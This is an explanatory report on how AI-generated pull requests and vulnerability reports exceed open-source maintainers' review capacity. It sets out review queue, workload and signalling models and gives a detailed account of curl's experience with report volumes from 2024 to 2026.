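# When machine-generated contributions exceed a software project's capacity for human review

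## How outside work enters a software project and who checks it

Anyone may read, use and change the source code of open-source software. Phones, cars, cloud systems and AI platforms contain it, usually as components that other programs build on. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, cites an estimate from a Harvard Business School paper that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software if open-source software did not exist.

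Most open-source projects accept work from strangers, who can propose a change to the code, file a public bug report or feature request (an "issue"), or privately warn the project about a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The project's maintainers decide how to handle each submission. They have the right to accept changes into the official code and are responsible for checking those changes.

Generative AI has made all of these submissions easy to produce, and since 2025 many projects have received more of them than their maintainers can check. At first much of the material was worthless, but maintainers still cannot keep up in 2026, when much of it is accurate.

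### From pull request to release

Contributors propose code changes through pull requests. In CPython, the standard version of the Python programming language, a contributor makes a personal copy of the code on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, edits that copy and runs the tests. The contributor then opens a pull request, asking Python's maintainers (the "core team") to merge the edit into the official version. Software checks the change first. One bot checks for a signed licensing agreement. Continuous integration, or CI, builds Python with the change and runs the test suite, and the project generally blocks a merge while any test is failing.

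A reviewer reads the changed lines, may try out the code, and sends comments to the contributor. The contributor revises the change, and review and revision continue until both are satisfied. A core team member then either rejects the change or merges it into the official code. Users get merged changes in the next feature release, and the core team may also copy bug fixes into older versions.

Human review can take a long time to begin. In the Python Developer's Guide's *Lifecycle of a pull request*, the core team asks contributors to be patient, because far more people submit pull requests than can review them and reviewing is nobody's paid job. The team asks contributors to wait a month before sending a first reminder. Many known bugs in Python already have fixes that cannot be merged because no one has reviewed them. The shortage of reviewers predates generative AI. *An Empirical Study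 of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) cites earlier research in which growing numbers of open pull requests were already straining reviewers.

Passing the tests shows only that the code does what the existing tests check for, so the reviewer has more to assess. Python's core team follows *Accepting pull requests* in the Python Developer's Guide and checks whether people are still debating the underlying issue, whether the change would break programs that rely on the old behaviour, whether the documentation has to change too, and which older versions need the fix. More generally, Robles and German (2026) write in *You can contribute if you* that maintainers must assess whether a contribution is correct, useful, maintainable and worth carrying forward as part of the project.

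Whoever accepts a feature also becomes responsible for bugs that turn up in it years later, when its author may be gone. So even a change without errors can be unwelcome, because the project may not need it or it may solve the problem in a way that makes later changes harder.

### From private report to public advisory

Vulnerability reports usually take a different route, because publishing a serious flaw before a fix exists would let attackers exploit it. The security team of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over networks, described its whole process in daniel.haxx.se's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

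At that time, a reporter submitted a suspected flaw through HackerOne, a platform for such reports, where only the reporter and the seven members of the security team could see it. Someone on the team usually answered within an hour. Several members then assessed the claim, which took from hours to days. If it seemed to have merit, they asked follow-up questions and ran the reporter's test code. The team closed most reports at this stage because they did not identify a security problem. Some described ordinary bugs, and the team moved those to the public tracker.

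For the small fraction of reports that held up, most of the work was still to come. The team and the reporter agreed on a severity level and worked out a patch. For low or medium severity, the team opened a normal public pull request without mentioning security in the description. For high or critical severity, it held the fix back until about 48 hours before the release. The team also wrote an advisory explaining the mistake, the affected versions and the change that had introduced it, and reserved a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. About a week before the release, the team told the people who package curl for open-source operating systems. On release day it published the fixed version, the CVE and the original report, and the reporter could then claim a bug bounty, a payment that depended on severity.

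curl has since changed two of these steps: it offers no bounty, and it asks reporters to submit low and medium severity flaws in public.

The team has to assess every vulnerability report, including the false ones. If a report is true, the team then has to write a patch and an advisory, handle the CVE and coordinate the release.

### How few people do the checking

Larger projects have triagers, who rank between outside contributors and maintainers and decide which submissions get attention and in what order. According to *Triage Team* in the Python Developer's Guide, Python's triagers label incoming issues and pull requests, alert the right core developer, and close submissions that have almost no chance of being accepted.

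Most projects have no ranks because they have only one maintainer. Open Source Security (2025) found about 7 million projects with a single maintainer among the 11.8 million in ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. For another 4 million, the number of maintainers was unknown. Popular projects are better staffed, but many still have only one maintainer. On npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, about 13,000 packages had more than a million downloads in a month, and roughly half of those had one maintainer. For PyPI, the Python equivalent, *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) compares several strategies for choosing which packages to support. The share with a single maintainer ranges from 23.7% to 42.6%, depending on the strategy.

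Projects with many contributors often depend on one or two of them for half of their changes. In *Do Good, Stay Longer*, Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani (2026) computed the "bus factor" of 185 conventional open-source projects, each with at least ten contributors. They defined it as the smallest number of people who together made half of all the recorded changes. The median was two.

In some projects nobody is checking anything. *weekend at bernies* (2026), a blog post about abandoned packages, covers the 5,874 code repositories behind the most heavily used packages in sixteen registries:

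| State of the repository | Share |
|---|---|
| Active: regular changes or a release in the past year | 48.8% |
| Dormant: little development, but someone with access still responds | 20.2% |
| Dead: formally archived, or people filed issues or pull requests and no one with access acted | 12.1% |
| Unknown: no activity, and nobody filed anything that would test it | 18.9% |

The definition of "dead" is cautious. Inactivity alone does not make a package "dead", because a small finished package may need no changes for years.

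### Why strangers contribute, and how a few of them stay

People send work to projects they do not belong to for several reasons. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021) found in its survey that learning was the top motive. Fun and sharing knowledge also remain motives, many contributors care about their careers, and fewer than a third take part for pay. Some people just need the software to work, although that motive ranks lower than it did in earlier surveys. An accepted change to a famous project also looks good to an employer, and reporting a vulnerability that is then confirmed brings public credit and sometimes a bounty. Most contributors mean well, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, but maintainers have long had reason to ask, "Are you really trying to help me, or just help yourself?"

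In the median conventional project that Ouf and colleagues studied, 56.6% of contributors contributed only once. About 5% reached the core group within a year, where "core" means the smallest set of people responsible for 80% of the changes. This definition measures activity rather than formal rights, but it gives a rough idea of a newcomer's chances. In projects with a social mission, 25.1% contributed only once and about 7% reached the core within a year.

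Contributors gain formal rights through a kind of apprenticeship. According to *How to join the core team* in the Python Developer's Guide, a core team member may invite someone whose changes are regularly accepted without extensive rewriting to join, and then becomes their mentor. The core team votes for seven days, and a candidate with two thirds of the votes gets the right to merge code unless the steering council objects. The documentation group at Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, requires at least five substantial pull requests and two sponsors before it accepts a new member. Google Summer of Code also brings newcomers into this route. Since 2005 it has paired them with mentors in more than 1,000 organisations and paid them a stipend, and some later return as mentors.

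Projects rely on submitted work as evidence about the person who sent it. Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mentorship, Interrupted* that code that passes every test used to suggest a capable author, but with generative AI, the person who sent it may be unable to write such code alone, explain it or maintain it. Robles and German make a related point about effort. When a contribution took real work, sending one showed some commitment, and a reviewer could treat a weak first attempt as the start of a longer investment in that person. A project that shuts out strangers to save time, as GitHub's newer settings allow, therefore also makes it harder to find its next reviewers.

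### A flood before generative AI

Automated scanning tools were producing waves of unwanted security and code quality reports before language models could. In 2020, Hacktoberfest offered a free T-shirt for contributing to open-source projects, and many people submitted spam pull requests to get one.

Every October DigitalOcean, a cloud hosting company, ran an event called Hacktoberfest to encourage open-source work. *Announcing Hacktoberfest 2020* (2020) offered participants a shirt or a planted tree for making four valid pull requests. *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest* recounts that a YouTube video that year showed thousands of people how to make trivial ones. A maintainer of the HTML Standard, writing on domenic.me, reported that 11 spam pull requests were closed on one repository in one day, before October had started in the writer's time zone. They arrived at about four an hour,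 and one added the heading "Great Work" to the project's front page. For each one, a maintainer had to open the page, judge the pull request, close and tag it, lock the discussion and report the sender, while notifications went out to the 485 people watching the repository.

On 3 October, DigitalOcean changed the rules so that a pull request counted only if the project had opted in or a maintainer had marked the request as accepted.

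DigitalOcean could do this because it had created the incentive. Reviewers could also recognise most of the junk at a glance. With generative AI, there is no organiser to appeal to and no end date. Reviewers may also have to study a submission closely before rejecting it, because the code is plausible and the explanation fluent even when the bug it claims to fix does not exist.

### Worthless work and too much good work

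"AI slop" has become the usual name for low-value AI-generated submissions, though its boundaries are unclear. Raskin and colleagues collected 1,786 pull requests that projects had marked as slop and read the discussions. Some maintainers pointed to concrete faults, such as failed builds or fixes that did not work. In 117 cases the maintainer's only stated reason was that the pull request looked AI-generated, and in 439 the maintainer gave no reason. The researchers acknowledge that the label may also have been applied to poor work by inexperienced humans.

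Other terms describe only how a submission was made. AI-assisted work is work that a person produced with AI tools, whether the tools tidied a paragraph or wrote most of the code. An agent-authored pull request comes from an AI system that works through a task by itself and now sometimes opens the pull request too. Either kind may be slop or excellent. Python's triagers apply their AI labels to submissions that break the project's guidelines on AI tools. Under the Python Developer's Guide, they should not apply the labels merely because the author used such tools or disclosed using them.

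A project's review capacity is the number of submissions its people can properly check in a given time. Saturation occurs when submissions arrive faster than that, and two easily confused problems can cause it. Some projects receive so many worthless submissions that reviewers lose hours checking them. Better filters or better models would help these projects. Other projects receive more good submissions than their people can handle. Filtering does little for them because most submissions deserve attention, and every accurate vulnerability report creates patching and publishing work.

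Better quality alone therefore does not solve the problem. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's technology policy council, as summarised by Zorz, accept that AI-written code may improve as models do, but argue that a human still has to assess the added volume. *weekend at bernies* reports that the tools that fill maintainers' inboxes with slop are also increasingly finding real security flaws. In May 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* reported that merged pull requests on the site had nearly doubled in a year. Someone accepted each of those, so rejected junk cannot explain the rise. The figure is only suggestive, however, because it covers all of GitHub and does not separate strangers' contributions from teams' work on their own projects.

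## Models of why review falls behind when producing becomes cheap

A few simple models show why review slows down well before reviewers reach full capacity, and why better submissions can add to their load. The worked examples use round numbers for illustration, not measurements from any project.

### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose one reviewer can check an average of 10 pull requests a week, and new ones arrive at random times. Call the reviewer's capacity μ and the arrivals per week λ. In the simplest model from queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines), a pull request spends on average

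T = 1 / (μ − λ)

weeks in the system, counting both the wait and the review itself. With 8 arrivals a week, T is half a week. With 9.5, it is two weeks. Submissions have risen by less than a fifth and the delay has quadrupled, although the reviewer can still, on average, check everything that comes in.

The delay grows because a reviewer cannot save unused time for busier weeks. If four pull requests arrive one week and fourteen the next, the reviewer runs out of work in the first week and falls behind in the second. Clearing the backlog takes more quiet weeks, which become rarer as the arrival rate approaches the reviewer's capacity.

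If 12 pull requests arrive each week, the formula no longer applies, because the queue never settles at a stable length. The reviewer can check only 10 a week, so the backlog grows by two a week, or about 104 a year.

The calculation assumes that there is a single reviewer, that pull requests arrive at random times and that each stays in the queue until it is reviewed. It also assumes a particular random distribution of review times, and review times for agent-authored pull requests may vary more than that. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 such pull requests merged instantly, while others drew maintainers into long exchanges that the agents often abandoned. More variation lengthens the queue even if the average review time stays the same, because one slow review delays everything behind it. If the variance of review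 times is four times as large, the delay at 8 arrivals a week rises from 0.5 weeks to 1.1.

The least realistic assumption is that the reviewer eventually checks everything. To keep its backlog stable with 12 arrivals and capacity for 10, a project must close or merge a sixth of its submissions without a proper review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers, so its queue length would have been a poor measure of how overloaded they were.

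*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that review will fall behind production for work by AI agents in general. Computing power drives down the cost of automating a task, but checking the result still takes scarce experts. This creates constant economic pressure to use unchecked work instead of waiting. Volunteer projects have fewer deadlines and can more easily let pull requests sit.

Speeding up a step that is not the bottleneck does not make the whole process faster. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) takes this point from Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints and applies it to code review. *NOVA* (2026) reaches a similar result mathematically for AI systems that search for new knowledge: when checking a candidate takes far more resources than generating it, checking capacity sets the rate of discovery. *NOVA* qualifies this for triage: if a system checks only some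 of its candidates, the best balance between generating and checking depends on how well it can rank them beforehand.

### The workload when reports get better

The queue treats all submissions alike, but a true vulnerability report creates far more work than a false one. A project's weekly workload from such reports is roughly

W = n(t + pf)

where n is the number of reports a week, t the hours it takes to assess one, p the confirmed rate and f the hours it takes to fix a real flaw and publish the fix. The team pays t for every report and f only for the real ones. With t = 3 and f = 10, compare a project that gets a few poor reports with the same project after the reports have become both more numerous and more accurate:

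| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week (n) | 4 | 8 |
| Confirmed rate (p) | 5% | 15% |
| Real flaws a week | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Hours assessing | 12 | 24 |
| Hours fixing and publishing | 2 | 12 |
| Total hours a week (W) | 14 | 36 |
| Hours of assessment per real flaw (t/p) | 60 | 20 |

Assessment now finds three times as many real flaws per report. The project finds six times as many in total, which is good for its users, but its maintainers have two and a half times as much work. More accurate reports account for some of that increase. If the project still received only four reports a week, a rise in the confirmed rate from 5% to 15% would increase the workload from 14 hours to 18. A maintainer who says that reports have improved may therefore be describing the same situation as one who says that the work has become unbearable.

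The formula also shows when filtering helps. A perfect filter that removed every false report without adding any work would cut the first workload by 81%, from 14 hours to 2.6. It would cut the second by 57%, from 36 hours to 15.6, which is still more than the 14 hours the project had before without a filter. If half the reports were real, the filter would save only 19%.

AI tools could also lower t and f. If they halved both, the second workload would be 18 hours, so the doubled volume and better accuracy would still outweigh the help. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) argue in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* that better models do not remove the limit, because as long as a human has to check or approve any part of a contribution, total review time grows with the number of contributions, while generating them still takes little effort. This holds only if the human work per contribution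 shrinks more slowly than the volume grows, which the formula does not guarantee. There is some reason to expect this in security work, because Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, says in *who cleans up after the vibe coding party* that AI tools are much better at finding problems than at fixing them, which would raise n faster than it lowers f.

Treating t as a constant leaves out two further demands on reviewers' time. Baltes and colleagues cite Stenberg's complaint from October 2026 that accurate AI-assisted reports were often hundreds of lines long and repetitive, which raises t. They also cite Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, on people who run the same AI tools and report the same bugs. Reviewers have to spend time recognising each duplicate of a real flaw, even though the project only has to fix the flaw once.

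### Effort as a signal

The effort behind a pull request used to be evidence of commitment, and at Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, it also earned the sender a review. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes how this stopped working in the autumn of 2026. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and the number of open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October.

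In economics, the theory of costly signalling, which goes back to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence, explains how an application or a pull request can reveal ability or commitment. It can do so if producing a good one takes less effort for capable, committed people than for everyone else, so that only they find it worthwhile. A tool that lets everyone produce a polished result with little effort removes that difference.

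The best measurements come from Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), which studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in how well an application was tailored to the job as much as a $26 lower bid, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. After the models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. In the paper's simulation of a market without written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

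A reviewer can run code as well as read it, unlike a cover letter. But running and reading the code is the laborious part of review, and the maintainer has to decide whether to do it before knowing what the code contains.

Let q be the chance that a submission is worth accepting, V its value to the project if it is, and c the cost of reviewing it. Reviewing then brings an expected gain of qV − c, and ignoring the submission brings zero. So a maintainer who wants to use time well should review only if

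qV > c

or, in words, if the chance of value times the value exceeds the cost. If a good pull request is worth 10 hours to the project and a review takes one hour, the maintainer should review when q is above 10%.

Now suppose that 100 newcomers a year each used to send one pull request, and 40 of these were worth accepting. With q at 40%, reading them all made sense. AI tools then bring in another 700 pull requests from strangers, of which 20 are worth accepting, and the maintainer cannot tell them from the others without reading them. For a stranger's pull request, q is now 60 out of 800, or 7.5%. Under the rule, the maintainer should stop reading strangers' work, so 60 good contributions are lost, including 40 from the original newcomers, who have done nothing differently. Unknown newcomers lose review first because the maintainer has only the average to judge them by. A regular contributor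 whose pull requests are good 60% of the time still gets a review, because the maintainer can judge that person on their record.

Overload raises the threshold further. Saffron (2025) complains in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* that AI tools have made code easy to generate without making it easy to review. Review also takes time the maintainer could spend on other work. If an hour could have gone to a pull request that would bring the project three hours' worth of value, a stranger's work needs a q above 30% to be a better use of that hour.

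V may be falling at the same time. Part of V is the chance of gaining a future maintainer, which is why *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) calls open participation a long-term investment. A newcomer who only ran a tool on the code may learn nothing about the project from having the result accepted, and then this part of V disappears. Even when it remains, an overloaded maintainer has reason to ignore it, because the benefit arrives years later and the backlog needs attention now.

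It is less clear how much of this should show up as a preference for established names. Such a preference did appear on Freelancer.com. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after the platform launched an AI writing tool, the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52%, while the correlation between workers' reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Code reviewers' self-reports differ. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people with code-review experience what makes a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible. A professional response to the first feedback was highly influential for 82.4% and evidence of testing for 81.2%, but an active GitHub profile for only 23.4%.

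These are stated preferences, and newcomers can only respond well to feedback if they get some. Raskin and colleagues collected pull requests that projects had already marked as slop. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours. Maintainers gave the author's profile as a reason in 82 of 1,779 cases, a small but not negligible share. Raskin and colleagues also found bots that flagged pull requests because the author's account was new.

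A quick first test can reconcile the survey with the threshold rule. Suppose the maintainer spends three minutes asking each of the 800 strangers to explain and test their change, which takes 40 hours. If 150 reply convincingly and 50 of the 60 good contributions are among them, q for that group is a third and reviewing is worthwhile again. The project spends 190 hours in total and gains 500. This works only while a convincing reply takes some understanding or effort, and Lamb already reports closing pull requests whose contributors answered review comments with unedited agent output.

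### Review as a shared resource

The queue and the threshold rule take the number of submissions as given. Baltes and colleagues explain why people send so many by comparing reviewers' time to the pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons. Each herder gains the full benefit of adding an animal but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else who uses the pasture, so herders keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

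The contributor gets the credit or the chance of a bounty, and a reviewer does the checking. Suppose sending a pull request is worth half an hour of a contributor's time, because it fills out an online profile, and reviewing it takes a maintainer an hour. Nobody would spend eight hours writing the code for that reward, but a contributor would spend five minutes getting an AI tool to write it. The maintainer still loses the hour, so unless the code is useful, the two of them together are worse off. Economists call the maintainer's loss an externality because it falls on someone other than the person who caused it.

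*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, defines slop as work that looks competent on the surface, takes far less effort than it would without AI, and comes in bulk, which fits this account. The study examined 1,154 online posts in which developers used the phrase "AI slop", so it is a good source for how the burden feels and what people blame for it. It cannot show how common the problem is, because people who were content with AI contributions had little reason to use the phrase.

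The comparison with a pasture is imperfect because maintainers can refuse outside work altogether, whereas Hardin's herders could not fence the land. Refusing outside work, however, also keeps out the newcomers a project needs. Baltes and colleagues accept that ruin is avoidable and draw on Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that preserved shared resources by making and enforcing their own rules. They propose, for example, that projects require evidence of testing before review starts and restrict people who repeatedly break the rules.

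A reviewer's time also renews every week, unlike overgrazed land. The lasting damage would come from reviewers giving up. Lamb found it "deeply demotivating" to be unable to give every contributor a proper review. This suggests the risk is real, although one maintainer's account is little evidence of how many leave.

Accurate reports fit the comparison least well. Stenberg does not count them as slop, because they identify real problems. Baltes and colleagues reply that the reports' excessive length is slop, since it takes reviewers' time without helping them. That seems right about the padding, but a short, accurate and original report also takes maintainers many hours. It benefits everyone who uses the software, so discouraging it would do harm. Projects lack people to fix the reported problems, and rules against overuse do not provide more of them.

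### When users stop visiting

Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, locate the danger elsewhere, in the reasons people have for publishing open-source software at all. "Vibe coding" means building software by telling an AI system what one wants and letting it write the code. The AI system often picks open-source packages to build on, and its user may never learn which ones. The model rests on four main assumptions:

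1. A developer pays the cost of writing a package before finding out how good it will be.
2. Releasing the package as open source brings a further fixed cost for packaging, documentation and upkeep, and the developer releases it only if the reward covers that cost.
3. The reward depends on how many people use the package directly. They read the documentation, ask questions and may hire the developer or buy a paid version. People who use the package through an AI agent bring the developer nothing.
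4. Existing software is an input to new software, so a larger and better stock of packages makes the next one cheaper to write.

AI then has two opposing effects on developers. It encourages them by making software easier to write, and it discourages them by diverting users away from direct contact. In the short run, while developers use AI but most users still visit projects directly, only the first effect matters and more people write software. In the long run, the second effect outweighs the first. If a share v of all use goes through AI, the reward per user falls to (1 − v) times its old level, and the number of released packages falls in the same proportion.

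Koren and colleagues consider the case where v is 70%. Development becomes about 12% cheaper, which could make up for a fall in reward of about 11%, but the reward falls by 70%. With the paper's preferred parameter values, the formulas give 70% fewer released packages and leave users about 36% worse off, even after counting the convenience of AI. The number of developers would hold steady only if people who use packages through AI brought in at least 84% of what direct users bring in, or if at least 84% of developers' rewards came from sources that do not depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, much as music streaming services pay artists.

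Koren's team gives the example of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages. Its creator said that traffic to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue close to 80%, while the toolkit was more popular than ever. According to *who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, the team also found that packages that coding models often recommend gained many downloads without a matching gain in engagement.

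Koren and colleagues also point to the decline of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions, but this example is weaker. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) shows that monthly questions peaked in March 2014, more than eight years before ChatGPT. ChatGPT does seem to have accelerated the decline, since research that both papers cite found a further drop after its release, relative to comparable forums.

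A more basic objection is that many maintainers never earned anything from visitors, since most contributors are motivated by things other than pay, such as learning and enjoyment. Koren and colleagues answer that engagement should be read broadly to include being noticed by other developers and finding work. This covers careers and reputation but not enjoyment. If most of the reward for running a typical project does not depend on how others use it, that project may already be near the 84% mark, and the predicted collapse would be limited to projects like Tailwind that depend on visitors for income. The model also leaves out companies that sell software, and one of its key values, how readily users swap one package for another, comes from research on video games.

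SlashGear's *Looks Like Vibe Coding Is Just As Problematic As Everyone Thought* repeats Koren's argument, from an interview with 404 Media, that AI tools cannot keep relying on a frozen stock of existing open-source code. The argument is persuasive because software needs constant repair, but it does not settle how many new packages are needed.

In Koren's model, which has no review queue, a user who files a bug report is a source of reward, while in a queue model the same user is a source of work. Both can be true of one project, since it may lose users who read its documentation and gain strangers who run an AI tool over its code. In Koren's formulas, the number of released packages is proportional to the reward per user divided by the fixed cost of releasing. As a rough extension, if a surge in submissions doubled that cost, the number of packages would halve even if no users left. Developers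 could avoid this by publishing their code and refusing outside contributions.

### Predictions that the data can test

| Model | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Delays grow much faster than submissions as a project nears capacity. Beyond it, the backlog grows steadily or more work goes through without human review. | Submissions double while reviewers, delays and the share of work with human review stay the same. |
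| Workload formula | As the confirmed rate rises, fixing takes a larger share of the hours, and the total does not fall unless reports become fewer or quicker to handle. | Total hours fall as accuracy rises, with the number of reports and the time per report unchanged. |
| Review threshold | The merge rate of one-time contributors falls more than that of established ones, most of all in overloaded projects. | Both fall equally, or newcomers fare no worse where the load is heaviest. |
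| Commons | Submissions concentrate where the sender gains something, and fall when a project removes the reward or makes sending costlier. | Removing the reward or adding a cost changes nothing. |
| Koren | Downloads rise while questions, documentation visits and income fall. Later, developers release fewer new packages. | Engagement keeps pace with downloads, or releases keep growing long after most use goes through AI. |

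The Koren model is the hardest to refute in the near term because it allows for an early boom and does not specify when it would end. Malo and colleagues report that public software creation rose sharply around early 2025, which is consistent with such a boom but provides little evidence about the long run.

A different problem with the threshold rule is that a falling merge rate among one-time contributors could mean either that maintainers have stopped reading strangers' work or that the work has become worse while they read it as carefully as before. In the worked example, both happen at once. Separating the two requires knowing how good the rejected pull requests were, which maintainers don't learn if they close them unread.

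## One project's record: vulnerability reports to curl, 2024 to 2026

Few projects have documented their vulnerability reports as closely as curl. The team publishes most reports after closing them, including the false ones, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, regularly publishes figures on his blog and in a weekly email. The project has changed its rules several times since 2025, so there are figures from before and after each change.

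Stenberg estimates that up to 30 billion copies of curl are in use in phones, cars, televisions and servers. The code is about 176,000 lines of C, a language in which a small memory error can let an attacker take over a program. The team therefore puts security reports ahead of all other work.

### Fabricated reports and the end of the bounty

curl opened its bug bounty in April 2019. It paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk that Stenberg gave in February 2026. In the early years about one report in six described a real vulnerability.

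The quality of reports began to slip in the second half of 2024 and fell badly in 2025. One report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. It included a proof of concept, setup instructions and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But the function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

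Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by early July 2025, about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine and about 20% were AI slop. The remaining three quarters identified no vulnerability but were not obviously machine-generated, though Stenberg suspected AI behind many of them. Filtering out all the recognisable slop would therefore have raised the share of genuine reports only from about 5% to a little over 6%.

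Three or four of the security team's seven members worked on each report for 30 minutes to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. With one report in twenty genuine, the team spent 30 to 240 hours assessing reports for every real vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all of that time. Eight reports had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote the post. By September the usual rate was three or four a week, according to his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

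The team tried several deterrents before it gave up the bounty. In May 2025, Stenberg announced that every reporter would have to say whether they had used AI and that the team would instantly ban anyone who sent slop (reproduced in Willison, 2025, a blog on software and AI). Stenberg said in the talk that the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Bans did little because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. A new account also avoids the lower reputation score that HackerOne gives people who send invalid reports. Public shaming had some effect, though not enough. Stenberg decided against charging a fee, which would have meant handling international payments and refunds and kept out some people with real findings.

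In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the bounty programme would stop on 31 January 2026. It had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had been above 15% in earlier years and below 5% since the start of 2025.

Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem. But according to figures from HackerOne, reports to curl rose sharply over four quarters, while reports to comparable open-source projects such as Ruby, Node and Rails stayed flat or fell slightly. Those projects paid bounties too, so something else must have made curl a more attractive target. Stenberg left open what it was. At the February talk, an audience member described a 600% rise in such reports at a project that had never offered a bounty.

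On 4 February Stenberg wrote that early data suggested ending the bounty might make little difference. Later that month he said that reports had fallen substantially. But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when it dropped the bounty, and some senders may not have found the new address. GitHub's system also lacked features the team wanted, such as ways to publish invalid reports and exchange private comments. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without a bounty.

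### Accurate reports in larger numbers

The reports also came back, at about twice the 2025 rate, but they were much better. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at or slightly above the 2024 level. A larger share of the remaining reports identified ordinary bugs. Slop was no longer a problem, although nearly every report showed signs of AI use. Stenberg inferred AI use from the wording and from duplicates so detailed and alike that people could hardly have written them independently.

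Better AI tools are more likely than the end of the bounty to be the main cause of the improvement. Ending the bounty may have helped at curl, because people who had sent invented flaws in the hope of a payment no longer had a reason to. But AI tools were improving over the same months, and curl's decision cannot explain what happened at other projects. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend, people from more than two dozen said yes, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and Django. He called the poll unscientific, and it reached only people who happened to see his question.

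curl's own experience with AI tools points the same way. By May, scans with several of them had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities. A year earlier, Stenberg had written that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help.

The change multiplied the number of real flaws reported to the team. With three or four reports a week and 5% confirmed, curl would have found a real vulnerability about every six weeks in 2025. With seven reports a week and 15% confirmed, it would find one every week. This is close to the worked example for the workload formula, in which an increase in both the number and accuracy of reports more than doubles the hours.

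In May the rate passed one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*. Some days were much worse. On Thursday 14 May, a public holiday in Sweden, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours. Stenberg's email *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* compares this to two months' worth of reports two years earlier. The team had assessed most of them by the following Monday. Stenberg wrote that it did not want to fall behind because nobody knew when the next such day would come.

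Stenberg works on curl full time, usually about 50 hours a week. He was now working more than ever and spending almost all his days on these reports, from checking claims to drafting advisories. His wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. By late May, the team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the June release, and by 12 June it had eighteen. Both figures were records for the project.

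The team spent much of its effort deciding whether genuine defects were also security problems. In April it confirmed a vulnerability, then reclassified it as just a bug. In May, someone scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had released only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, and sent the team the results. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected the other three because they described limitations that were already documented. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and almost all of these findings were correct.

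In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that this judgement takes hours to days per report, and longer for better reports. A reviewer can dismiss a fabricated report after finding that the function it describes does not exist, but when a report correctly describes an odd behaviour, the reviewer has to work out whether anyone could exploit it. Stenberg adds that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. The bottleneck at curl is therefore mostly judgement, along with the paperwork that follows.

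### A month without reports

In June the team announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). The HackerOne form would close on 1 July and reopen on 3 August, and the team would ignore reports sent by email. Ordinary bug reports and pull requests could continue, and companies with a paid support contract would still get full service. The team also delayed the next release by two weeks to leave time for whatever had piled up.

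The plan faced one formal obstacle. curl can issue its own CVE numbers, and organisations that do so must respond within 72 hours if someone publicly discloses a flaw that needs one. Stenberg answered that the body above curl in the CVE system could step in if necessary, but nobody had to.

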